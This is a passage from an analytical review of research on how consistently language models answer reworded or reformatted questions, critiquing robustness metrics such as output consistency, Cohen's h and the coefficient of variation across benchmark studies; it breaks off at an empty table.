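On film reviews, the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of items. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared this with a chance baseline, the consistency expected of a model with the same accuracy whose errors fall at random across items and versions. The baseline was 33% to 54%, so high accuracy alone would not have produced the consistency they observed. On BoolQ, the models beat the baseline by an average of 62.9 points. On the four harder datasets, the baseline was practically zero and the models were well above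 it.

Two other measures gave similar results. The first is the standard deviation of a model's scores across the versions of an item. It is zero whenever the score never changes, even if the model fails all 24 versions with several different wrong answers, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues counted steady success and steady failure separately. Steady success followed much the same pattern as output consistency. The second is the performance drop rate, the relative loss of accuracy after a change. The datasets fall in the same order on this measure, with IMDb the most robust and GPQA the least.

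These results add less support than the main one because both measures depend on whether answers are correct, so they overlap more with accuracy. The published formula for the drop rate also seems to be inverted. It divides the original score by the score on the changed version, which is impossible when the latter is zero, so the reported figures presumably come from a different calculation.

### Table reasoning

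For a second test, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used existing results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. All five had helped build it. *The Mighty ToRR* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on ten datasets, with about 100 items from each. The tasks included answering questions about financial reports, checking claims against Wikipedia tables and describing scientific results.

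Each table appeared in 35 formats. There were seven ways of writing it as text, such as HTML or comma-separated values, and each came either unchanged or with one of four alterations: reordered rows, reordered columns, rows and columns exchanged, or empty rows added. If \(s_{ic}\) is a model's score on item \(i\) in format \(c\), its robustness on a dataset is

\[
R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max_c s_{ic} - \min_c s_{ic}\Big).
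\]

When answers are scored as right or wrong, an item adds nothing to \(R\) if the model gets it right in at least one of the 35 formats and wrong in at least one other.

The best models in ToRR, a 2025 paper, had an average score of 0.50 and a robustness of about 0.70. The paper called even strong models brittle and recommended testing with many formats. No format was reliably better than the others, but the ranking of models often changed with the format. Going from one format to ten raised Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.35 on average. Two formats with 50 items gave about as reliable a ranking as one format with 100 items. Lunardi and colleagues had found much more stable rankings, but their models' scores were further apart, whereas six of the 14 models in ToRR scored between 0.43 and 0.46.

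The 2026 paper offers a different explanation for the same data, which is that models are fragile on these tasks because they have not yet mastered them. On WikiTableQuestions, a relatively easy dataset, most models scored 0.80 to 0.92 and their robustness was around 0.75. On FinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports, typical scores were about 0.40 and robustness was about 0.50. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness.

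The 0.91 correlation is described as a dataset-level result, but the overall scores of the 14 models in the 2025 paper also have a correlation of 0.91, so the figure probably compares models rather than datasets. If so, it shows that better models are more robust, which would also be true if robustness were a general quality of a model.

Results for individual datasets test this view more closely. Across models, the correlation between performance and robustness is about 0.98 on WikiTableQuestions but −0.11 on FinQA. The FinQA correlation is negative because of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest score (0.04) and the highest robustness (0.63) because it failed almost every question in almost every format. Without it, the correlation is 0.61. Eleven of the 14 models were more robust on WikiTableQuestions than on FinQA, which fits the view. The other three, all from Mistral, scored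 0.62 to 0.68 on WikiTableQuestions and at most 0.28 on FinQA, yet were more robust on FinQA. This is possible under ToRR's measure because a model that succeeds on some formats and fails on others has a wider range of scores than one that fails on all of them.

### Models with equal accuracy but unequal consistency

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that some models are more robust than others at the same level of accuracy. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy on BoolQ, but the larger was consistent on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%. On MMLU they were 6 points apart in accuracy and 40 points apart in consistency. The fitted line would predict consistency gaps of about 1 point on BoolQ and 6 points on MMLU.

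A less accurate model can be more consistent. Llama 4 Scout answered 88% of BoolQ questions correctly, compared with 94% for gpt-oss-20b. Llama 4 Scout beat its chance baseline by 70.4 points, which implies a consistency of roughly 75%.

The overall fit can be close despite such exceptions, because average accuracy ranges from 45% to 97% across the six datasets, while the nine models often score within a few points of each other on any one dataset. The line therefore mostly reflects differences between tasks. This supports the claim that the task matters more than the model, but it helps little in choosing between two models for the same task.

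Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say that models with similar scores on ToRR usually have similar robustness. They give the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which both scored 0.43 on FinQA and had robustness scores of 0.56 and 0.57. But Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2 72B scored 0.85 and 0.86 on WikiTableQuestions, and their robustness scores were 0.61 and 0.75.

### Less measurement, earlier deployment

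Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers could give less attention to measuring and improving robustness in isolation, because it is likely to rise along with performance. They also conclude that people who deploy models could treat very high performance on a task as a sign that a model will behave consistently on it. By that standard, models would not be ready for sensitive uses that involve the kinds of tasks in today's hardest benchmarks, but they might be ready for older tasks that researchers have stopped studying.

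They also acknowledge that they tested no closed models, because of cost, and only light changes that preserve meaning. Their conclusions may not extend to strong adversarial attacks, changes of meaning or tool use.

The results don't fully support the advice on deployment. Even on film reviews, between 6% and 19% of items got at least two different answers. BERT's results on the IMDb contrast sets also showed that a model with high accuracy on ordinary reviews can miss an edit that reverses the opinion.

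A developer who has tried only one wording may also overestimate how well the model can do the task. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), the small model Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.913 on a task with one wording and 0.551 with a neutral rewording. Averaging accuracy over 24 versions, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did, would have exposed the problem, but running that many versions is already most of a robustness test.

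### Evidence from other studies

*GraphInstruct* (2026), a benchmark in which models generate graphs, also found that better models tended to vary less between prompting strategies, based on 11 models and four strategies. The link was much weaker than in the study by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. Average quality explained 40% of the variance in sensitivity to prompting strategy, and the 95% confidence interval for the slope just included zero.

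Faghih and colleagues, who reworded the questions themselves and included closed models, likewise found that larger models were steadier, as were models that reasoned at length before answering. But a model could be equally accurate on two tasks and steadier on one of them. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, five models were 94% to 95% accurate with the original wording, yet each was right with some wordings and wrong with others on 15% to 17% of the problems. Three of these models were about as accurate on the competition problems of MATH-500, but their answers varied in this way on only 6% to 8% of them. Faulty rewordings may explain some of the difference, since all five models lost a similar amount of accuracy, four to six points, on the reworded GSM8K problems.

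Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, found a similar relationship but reached the opposite conclusion about reporting. They had one model, Qwen-plus, respond to 12,000 instructions in 11 wordings each, and a language model acting as judge scored the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had a smaller spread in scores between wordings, and a straight line explained 70% of the variance. Xie and colleagues nevertheless call sensitivity to wording a basic dimension of a model's ability that researchers should report explicitly.

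Part of the correlation between average score and spread is unavoidable, because an average close to 100 leaves little room for spread, and a single bad response lowers the average and widens the spread. Some of the rewritings also made the instruction vaguer, which could reasonably lead to a worse answer. A further experiment suggests that stability doesn't depend on competence alone. When a program rewrote coding prompts with more technical terms and explicit directions, variation fell by 40.7% and average performance stayed the same or improved.

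Research on agents covers some of the conditions that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests whether agents that use a computer to shop still make the best purchase when the site steers them towards another. With little reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 never made the best purchase, GPT-5.5 made it 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90%. Robustness therefore rose with capability, but the models still made the best purchase less often than they did without the steering.

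*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) gives less support to the idea that competence brings robustness. In its tests, agents work through scientific problems over several turns while testers introduce disturbances. More accurate agents were not necessarily more robust, and some lost considerably more performance than weaker ones. Agents could also continue through the remaining steps after their scientific reasoning had deteriorated, so completing the task did not show that the work was sound.

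## The view that much measured fragility comes from the measurement

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues accept that models fail robustness tests and ask why, but a test can record a failure when the model has made no mistake. The scoring program may mark a correct answer wrong, the altered question may have a different answer from the original, or the answer key may be wrong. Researchers have found each of these faults in published tests, and correcting them can make a model look much more robust.

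### Right answers marked wrong

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, all since superseded, on six benchmarks, presenting each question in twelve prompt templates. For multiple-choice questions, the templates differed in their instructions, option labels (such as "[A]" or "Option 1") and required reply format. The models always generated the most probable next word.

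Hua and colleagues first scored the answers by the rigid methods that many benchmarks use. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about novels and film scripts, a program counted the words that an answer shared with the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and a model writes "Fifty years", half the words match in each direction, so

\[
F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 + 0.5} = 0.5.
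\]

The answer is right but gets only half the credit. A template that led a model to spell out its numbers would lower the model's score without making any answer worse.

On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the program used log-likelihood scoring, which picks the option the model gives the highest probability instead of checking a written answer. This may go wrong when the template asks for a reply such as "I have chosen option B", because the most likely first word is then "I", and the program may be comparing options that all have tiny probabilities at that point.

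Hua and colleagues then scored the same tests with an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Under the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

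The ranking of models also became steadier. Hua and colleagues compared the rankings under each pair of templates using Spearman's correlation. If \(d_k\) is the difference between model \(k\)'s positions in the two rankings of \(K\) models, then

\[
\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}.
\]

Identical rankings score 1. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking gives 1 − (6 × 2)/60 = 0.8. The table shows the average over all pairs of templates.

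| Benchmark | Models compared | Rigid scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, a rule-based program can work as well as a judge. It simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equal, so it doesn't penalise a model for writing the right answer in another form. GPQA rankings stayed unstable even under the judge. Kodavali and Singh found that most models of a similar size do little better than guessing on GPQA. The order of the four models there may therefore be largely due to chance.

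Hua and colleagues also found the improvement in Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, so it doesn't depend on recent models having become steadier. Scoring with the judge cut the model's standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.018 and raised its average accuracy from 37% to 56%.

These results cast most doubt on tests that vary the template, such as Sclar and colleagues' comparison of layouts, and less on the answer changes that Lunardi and colleagues recorded. They also took the most probable option as the model's answer, but they reworded the question rather than the template, so any mismatch between the requested reply and the scored options should have been about the same for every wording.

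### Variation in the judge

An LLM judge can itself be sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) takes up this objection to Hua and colleagues' solution and argues that testers should measure a judge's sensitivity before relying on it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tried two equivalent judging prompts on ten questions, with 20 trials for each, and the majority verdict changed between the prompts on several questions.

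Hua and colleagues repeated their ARC-Challenge scoring with GPT-4o mini as judge. The standard deviation changed by less than 0.002 for six of the seven models, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash it was 0.020 when the model judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o mini judged them. Most of the variation in Gemini's self-judged scores therefore seems to come from the judging.

Still, the judging was easy because these judges could compare each reply with the correct answer. Gemini's verdicts agreed closely with human raters' verdicts, with an overall Cohen's κ of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. κ was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where answers are free text.

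### What people found when they checked the answers

The human raters were three students, who checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template. The share was 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 86% on ARC-Challenge, but 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA.

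Correctness changed with the template on 27% of all questions and on nearly half of those from GPQA, so Hua and colleagues' conclusion that templates have minimal impact on correctness is too strong. The standard is strict, since one differing result in twelve is enough to count a question as changed. Some templates also changed more than the wording. On MATH they came with different worked examples, and on NarrativeQA some imitated a game show or a crime story. The raters had instructions to mark ambiguous answers as wrong, which may account for a few more of the changes. But rigid answer matching can't account for any of them, because people read every answer.

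How can so many results change while the average stays still? Suppose that a new wording turns a share \(L\) of the answers from right to wrong and a share \(G\) from wrong to right. Then

\[
\text{change in accuracy} = G - L, \qquad \text{share of results that changed} = G + L.
\]

If ten of a model's answers to 100 questions change from right to wrong and ten others change from wrong to right, its accuracy stays the same even though 20 results have changed. Standard deviations and rankings depend only on average accuracy, so a better scoring method can lower the standard deviations and make the rankings more stable without making individual answers more consistent.

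\(G\) and \(L\) can be calculated from the study by Faghih and colleagues, who compared the result on the original wording with the majority result across all wordings. On competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 3.8 points higher by majority result, but 22.0% of its results differed between the two methods, so it must have gained 12.9% of the questions and lost 9.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy on these problems did not change, but it gained about 4.9% of the questions and lost about 4.9%.

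Poor scoring is an unlikely explanation here. Faghih and colleagues' scoring program treated equal numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer, and the models again chose the most probable words. They kept a rewording only if a language model confirmed that it asked for the same information as the original and a second program confirmed that each implied the other. Their conclusions stayed the same under a stricter check with several judges.

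### Altered texts that mislead people too

Those checks matter because a program that alters a text can easily change its correct answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, examined how often this happens when a program searches for changes that fool a model. They applied 14 methods of attack to five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, including film reviews and natural language inference. The automatic attacks targeted three models based on BERT and RoBERTa. An altered text then had to pass four filters:

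1. If it fooled the model it was made for, it also had to fool the other two.
2. If the attack replaced individual words, it could change at most 15% of them. If it rewrote whole sentences, only the versions most similar to the original survived.
3. Five people labelled the text, and at least four had to agree.
4. The label they chose had to be the original one.

The people had first passed a training round by labelling 20 ordinary examples and getting at least 85% right. So a text that confused them was probably unclear or had a new correct answer.

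The paper's details don't support its abstract's claim that around 90% of the altered texts changed the original meaning or misled the annotators. The first two filters removed 60% to 80% of the texts before anyone read them, and a text that fools only one model can still be valid. Of the texts that remained, annotators rejected about 30% to 40% through low agreement and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed. They therefore rejected roughly half or more of what they read, which is still enough to make an unfiltered attack a poor test of robustness.

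Typing errors passed the filters more often than most other changes, and people agreed more on how to label the texts that contained them. Chen and colleagues' raters likewise accepted light misspellings far more often than light synonym substitutions.

Even after filtering, the models did badly. DeBERTa, the best of them, averaged 92.7 on the ordinary GLUE tasks and 60.9 on the adversarial ones, while ELECTRA fell from 93.2 to 41.7. These drops are real failures in that people could still label the texts. But they don't show how fragile the models were in ordinary use, because an automatic attack got into the test only if it had already fooled three models. The human accuracy of 85% to 92% is also less impressive than it looks, because Wang, Xu and colleagues calculated it by comparing one randomly chosen annotator with the majority of five, and a text got into the test only if at least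 four of the five agreed.

### Wrong answer keys

A faulty answer key affects some measures of reliability much more than others. Rabanser and colleagues calculated their reliability scores on all 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and again on only the 26 verified tasks, which excluded 24 with wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was much higher on the verified tasks. Predictability and safety also improved for almost every agent, with the largest gains in calibration, but consistency and robustness improved for only some agents.

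As an invented example, suppose an agent solves 20 of the 26 verified tasks with the original wording and 17 with casual wording. It is always 80% confident, and its outcome consistency on the verified tasks is 0.70. The faulty keys mark it wrong on the other 24 tasks every time.

| | 26 verified tasks | All 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original wording | 77% | 40% |
| Accuracy, casual wording | 65% | 34% |
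| Prompt robustness | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Rabanser and colleagues attribute the improvement in calibration to the faulty keys in the full set, which make the agent look badly overconfident by rejecting correct answers it is sure of. The robustness ratio stays the same because the 24 tasks add no successes to either accuracy figure. Outcome consistency is higher with the faulty keys because the metric treats a task that always fails as perfectly consistent, so a measurement fault can hide fragility as well as exaggerate it.

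Real faults do not always follow this pattern. An ambiguous instruction may lead an agent to succeed on some runs and fail on others, which would lower its consistency. This may be why the scores moved in both directions. The safety scores may have improved because an agent is more likely to break a rule when the task is unclear. The comparison also removed the faulty tasks instead of repairing them, so some of the gains may have come from the remaining tasks being easier.

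### Rewording medical questions

Medical studies from 2026 show how much the scoring method matters when the stakes are high. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) changed the words or the sentence structure of 100 medical exam questions and gave them to five older models, including GPT-3.5 and BioBERT. It mainly measured how closely responses resembled the reference answer, how often they were valid, and how often they followed the instructions. When the sentence structure changed, the share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to 93–95%.

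One example shows the weakness of the similarity measure. The correct diagnosis was chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and the response to the unaltered prompt had a similarity score of 0.97. After a change of vocabulary, the model gave the same diagnosis but labelled it "My answer is" instead of "answer", which broke an instruction but would not harm a patient. The score fell to 0.75. A response with the wrong diagnosis scored 0.67. In this case, new labels and phrasing lowered the score by 0.22, and the change to a wrong diagnosis lowered it by only a further 0.08.

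Some of the altered questions are doubtful too. For example, Alkaeed lists "stethoscope" as a synonym for "auscultation", which means listening to the body's sounds. Alkaeed's conclusion that medical models are not inherently safe may be true, but these measurements are weak evidence for it. Similarity scores can also miss a misplaced "not" or the wrong stage of a disease, as Alkaeed acknowledges, so they may make a dangerous answer look stable.

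Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, used a more careful method that compares models' conclusions regardless of wording. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in both a positive and a negative way, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" The evidence was the same both times, so the conclusion should have been too. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each response by whether it described the medical outcome as higher, lower or the same with the treatment, or as uncertain.

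Yun and colleagues also asked the same positive question twice. The two conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% when one question was positive and the other negative. About 24% of pairs therefore disagreed even when the wording was identical, because the models ran at their default temperature and the judge may have misread some responses. Changing the framing raised disagreement by about four points, a small but statistically significant increase. Without the repeated question as a baseline, the full 28% disagreement would have seemed to come from framing. Variation between answers to identical questions also matters to patients, but it is a problem of consistency rather than sensitivity to framing.

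Framing had a larger effect in multi-turn conversations, where agreement was 78.4% for repeated conversations and 70.7% for opposite ones. However, the user in these conversations also mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, and finally said they had decided to take or avoid the treatment, so the models were responding to social pressure as well as wording. Replacing technical terms with plain language made no significant difference to agreement, perhaps because the models were given the same trial summaries.

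Yes/no questions avoid most scoring problems because a correct answer can rarely take an unexpected form. *PSF-Med* (2026) gives examples from MedGemma 4B, a Google model that can answer questions about medical images. The model answered no when asked whether the lung in a chest X-ray was hyperinflated, but yes when asked whether the X-ray showed signs of hyperinflation. In some less clear examples, "pneumothorax" is paraphrased as "a collapsed lung" and "atelectasis" as "lung collapse", although pneumothorax and atelectasis are different conditions. A model that distinguishes them could reasonably change its answer when the paraphrase blurs the difference.

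*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), another study of medical image models, found that only ten of 114 changed answers came from invalid paraphrases, which altered the type of clinical question or reversed its meaning. Answers changed more often when the model was already unsure. In a random pair of questions, one whose answer changed and one whose answer didn't, the model was less certain about the first about 82% of the time. This pattern fits the view that fragility comes from a weak grasp of the task better than the view that it comes from the test.

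## Whether a robustness figure says more than accuracy does

If a model's answers change mostly where it understands the task poorly, its accuracy may already show most of what a robustness test would. How much the test adds depends partly on the formula, because some formulas give a model a higher score for being accurate and others don't.

Suppose that rewording a set of questions lowers model A's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.81 and model B's from 0.30 to 0.21. If \(a_0\) is accuracy on the original questions and \(a_1\) is accuracy on the reworded ones, the absolute drop \(D\), the robustness ratio \(R\) and Cohen's \(h\), a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, are

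\[
D = a_0 - a_1, \qquad R = \frac{a_1}{a_0}, \qquad h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{a_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{a_0}.
\]

Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right in every wording. The coefficient of variation, \(\sigma/\mu\), is the standard deviation of a model's scores divided by their mean.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Which looks steadier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 0.09 | 0.09 | Neither |
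| Robustness ratio | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| Worst-case accuracy | 0.71 to 0.81 | 0 to 0.21 | A |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.05 | 0.18 | A |
| Cohen's *h*, ignoring the sign | 0.26 | 0.21 | B |

(Worst-case accuracy is a range because it depends on whether a model gets the same questions wrong in both wordings.)

Cohen's *h* favours B because it measures how easy a change is to detect. Accuracy varies less by chance near 0% or 100% than near 50%. In a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.9 points for a model at 90% and 1.4 points for one at 30%, so A's fall is clearer evidence of a real change. That doesn't make A's fall more harmful, since both models lose 90 right answers per 1,000. Counting errors instead of right answers also favours B, because A's error rate nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%, while B's rises by about an eighth, from 70% to 79%.

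### Applying Cohen's *h* to single questions

Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proposed Cohen's *h* to replace the more common performance drop rate, which has two faults. The drop rate is the fall in score divided by the original score, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives 87.5% but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −700%. It is also undefined when a model gets the original question wrong and an altered version right. For example, Llama2-Chat 13B wrongly said that the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous, but answered correctly when the question was in capital letters or had no question mark. Testers who use the drop rate usually leave such questions out, which can bias the average. Cohen's *h* is defined for every pair of scores, and it is 1.57 for a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 and −1.57 for the reverse.

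Ackerman and colleagues calculate *h* for each question, divide it by π so that it runs from −1 to 1, and average the results. If each question has only one altered version, its score is −1 when a right answer becomes wrong, 1 when a wrong answer becomes right and 0 otherwise. The average then equals the change in accuracy, so models A and B would tie. Whether *h* favours B therefore depends on whether the tester applies it to the totals or to each question.

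They also averaged the size of the change regardless of its direction, so that gains and losses would not cancel out. They tested seven open models on three datasets: PopQA (factual questions), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and SIGA (statements that may be abusive towards a social group). The altered versions were paraphrased or had typing errors or unusual capital letters, and some BoolQ items had an irrelevant passage added.

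| | Accuracy, PopQA | Instability, PopQA | Accuracy, BoolQ | Instability, BoolQ | Accuracy, SIGA | Instability, SIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 13% | 0.06 | 92% | 0.05 | 79% | 0.09 |
| Llama2-Chat 13B | 29% | 0.12 | 84% | 0.11 | 81% | 0.16 |
| Llama3-Instruct 70B | 37% | 0.15 | 89% | 0.07 | 80% | 0.07 |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 39% | 0.16 | 89% | 0.07 | 79% | 0.10 |

Across all seven models, the correlation between accuracy and instability is +0.99 on PopQA, −0.91 on BoolQ and −0.12 on SIGA. More accurate models were less stable on PopQA and more stable on BoolQ, while accuracy and stability had little relationship on SIGA. We would expect this from a measure that counts a question as stable if the model always gets it wrong. Flan-T5-XXL answered few PopQA questions correctly, so few of its answers could change from right to wrong. On BoolQ the models already got most questions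 right, so higher accuracy mainly meant fewer questions that they got right only some of the time.

Ackerman and colleagues observe that the most accurate recent models were less robust than Flan-T5-XXL. Most of that difference comes from PopQA, and on SIGA Llama3 was the most stable of the seven models. Models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in robustness. On SIGA, Llama2-Chat and Llama3 were one point apart in accuracy, but Llama2-Chat was more than twice as unstable.

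The choice of measure can also change which perturbation looks worse. On PopQA, superficial changes such as typing errors lowered Llama3's accuracy from 37% to 32%, while paraphrases lowered it only to 34%. But instability was higher for paraphrases (0.15) than for superficial changes (0.12). Ackerman and colleagues say that paraphrases caused a larger drop in performance on all three datasets, but on PopQA this is true of instability and not of accuracy.

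### Consistency across kinds of text

Yu, Khan and Xu (2022), in *Measuring Robustness for NLP*, propose the coefficient of variation as a measure of how steadily a system performs on different kinds of text. They object to worst-case measures because a system that fails badly once in a million cases would rank below one that is erratic all the time. They think robustness should describe typical behaviour, and they count a consistently terrible system as robust.

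They trained or obtained four English–French translation models, each built on a different kind of text, and ran them on sentences of all four kinds. They also included Apertium, another translation system. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matches a human translation.

| System | Average BLEU | Variance | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on news | 32.5 | 724 | 0.83 |
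| Trained on biomedical text | 15.4 | 331 | 1.18 |
| Trained on TED talks | 10.4 | 206 | 1.39 |
| Trained on Reddit posts | 7.0 | 173 | 1.89 |
| Apertium | 1.8 | 49 | 3.83 |

Apertium is the steadiest system by variance and the news model is the most erratic, but the coefficient of variation exactly reverses the order. Yu and colleagues prefer the coefficient because the same variance is a more serious inconsistency when the average is low. But ranking these systems by the coefficient gives the same order as ranking them by average BLEU, so it adds nothing to a ranking by accuracy.

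The comparison with human judgement has the same weakness. Annotators tried the four trained models in pairs and decided which model in each pair was more consistent. They chose the model with the lower coefficient of variation in five of the six pairs, and the model with the higher average BLEU in the same five.

When answers are simply right or wrong, the overlap is complete. If a share \(p\) of a model's answers are right, their variance is \(p(1-p)\), and so

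\[
\frac{\sigma}{\mu} = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},
\]

which depends on nothing but accuracy. The coefficient can add something only if the tester first computes a score for each test set and then compares those scores. Yu and colleagues did this with four sentiment classifiers, which they tested on reviews of 21 kinds of product. The classifier trained on kitchen products had the lowest average accuracy, 59% compared with 64% for the others, but its accuracy varied least. (Their published formula divides the variance by the mean, although the translation figures fit the usual definition. The kitchen classifier is the steadiest under both.)

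Their other measure, (ε, γ)-robustness, starts from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can be far from its mean. For a score \(X\) with mean \(\mu\) and standard deviation \(\sigma\), the probability of being at least \(\varepsilon\) from the mean is at most \(\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2\). The measure compares the actual probability with that limit:

\[
\gamma = \Pr\big[\,|X-\mu| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \cdot \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2}.
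\]

A lower \(\gamma\) means that scores stay closer to the mean than the inequality guarantees, and Yu and colleagues treat this as greater robustness. Suppose a system's scores have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 8, and 20% of them are at least 10 points from the mean. The inequality's limit is \(8^2/10^2\), or 0.64, so \(\gamma\) is 0.2/0.64, or about 0.31.

However, dividing by the variance can make an erratic system look steady. If half of another system's scores are 0 and half are 60, its mean is also 30 and its standard deviation is 30. Every score is more than 10 points from the mean, but \(\gamma\) is only 100/900, or 0.11, which is better than the steadier system's 0.31. With \(\varepsilon\) set to 30, the erratic system's \(\gamma\) rises to 1, the worst possible value. A comparison is therefore misleading unless \(\varepsilon\) is at least as large as both standard deviations.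 This may partly explain why the news model, which had the largest variance, was also the most robust by this measure.

Yu and colleagues report that ranking four other translation systems by \(\gamma\) gave the same order as people's ranking, while ranking them by BLEU did not. But they calculated \(\gamma\) from people's scores for the translations, so the agreement is weak evidence that \(\gamma\) measures something accuracy does not.

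### Agreement over many versions

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used output consistency, which requires a model to give the same answer to all 24 versions of a question. If a model had the same chance \(p\) of being right on every version of every question, independently each time, it would get all \(n\) versions of a question right with probability \(p^n\). The table shows how quickly this probability falls.

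| Accuracy | 2 versions | 5 versions | 10 versions | 24 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.005 |

A 15-point difference in accuracy therefore becomes a gap between 29% and 0.5%. With so many versions, a consistency score would be closely linked to accuracy even if a model were no more consistent than its accuracy alone would make it.

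Real models do much better than this because some questions are easier for them than others, so their right answers are not spread at random. If \(p_i\) is the chance of being right on question \(i\), then

\[
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{24} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{24},
\]

and the two sides are equal only if all the questions are equally hard. Suppose a model always gets 70% of questions right, always gets 10% wrong and has an even chance on the remaining 20%. Its accuracy is 80%, but it gets all 24 versions right on about 70% of the questions instead of 0.5%.

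The chance baseline that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used is therefore easy to beat. Any model that is more likely to answer some questions correctly than others will score above it, including one that gives inconsistent answers to every question it hasn't mastered.

It is also possible to calculate how far accuracy restricts consistency without assuming anything about chance. If \(p\) is average accuracy over 24 versions and \(S\) is the share of questions that a model gets right in all of them, then

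\[
\max\big(0,\; 1 - 24(1-p)\big) \;\le\; S \;\le\; p.
\]

Accuracy alone guarantees steady answers only when it is almost perfect. At 95% accuracy, a model averages 1.2 errors in 24 answers, enough for one error on every question, so \(S\) could be anything from 0% to 95%. The minimum is still 0% at 95.8% accuracy, but it is 28% at 97% and 76% at 99%.

### Correlations across tasks and within one task

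Ashury-Tahan and colleagues pooled easy and hard datasets to get their 92.4% fit between accuracy and consistency. An invented example shows what pooling can hide:

| | Accuracy, easy task | Consistency, easy task | Accuracy, hard task | Consistency, hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 95% | 80% | 45% | 30% |
| Model Y | 94% | 90% | 44% | 40% |

A straight line fitted to these four data points explains 95% of the variance in consistency. But on each task, the slightly less accurate model is ten points more consistent. The line would therefore mislead someone choosing between X and Y, although it correctly predicts that both will be more consistent on the easy task.

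In the published figures, about 87% of the variance in accuracy across the 54 model-dataset pairs is between datasets, and only 13% is between models on the same dataset. If all nine models had the same consistency on each dataset, and that consistency followed the dataset's average accuracy perfectly, accuracy would still explain about 87% of the variance in consistency.

The 92.4% is higher than that, so more accurate models must have been somewhat steadier within datasets. Most of this evidence probably comes from MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which account for about 86% of the within-dataset variance in accuracy. On the film reviews, the models' accuracies were within two points of each other, so accuracy could hardly explain why their consistency ranged from 81% to 94%. In the ToRR results, too, the correlation within a single dataset ranged from very strong to slightly negative.

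Lunardi and colleagues also combined datasets, so each point in their analysis represents one model on one dataset. They take the positive correlation they found for larger models as a sign that such models become more robust as they improve. Part of the correlation may instead arise because some of the benchmarks were easier than others for those models.

### Accuracy and robustness in 15 agents

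Princeton's tracker allows a comparison without this problem, because all 15 agents attempted the same two benchmarks. The correlations below are calculated from its table and are not figures that Princeton reports. Multiplying an agent's accuracy by its prompt robustness ratio gives a rough estimate of its accuracy after rewording. (It is rough because the ratio has a cap of 1 and the table averages two benchmarks.)

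| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
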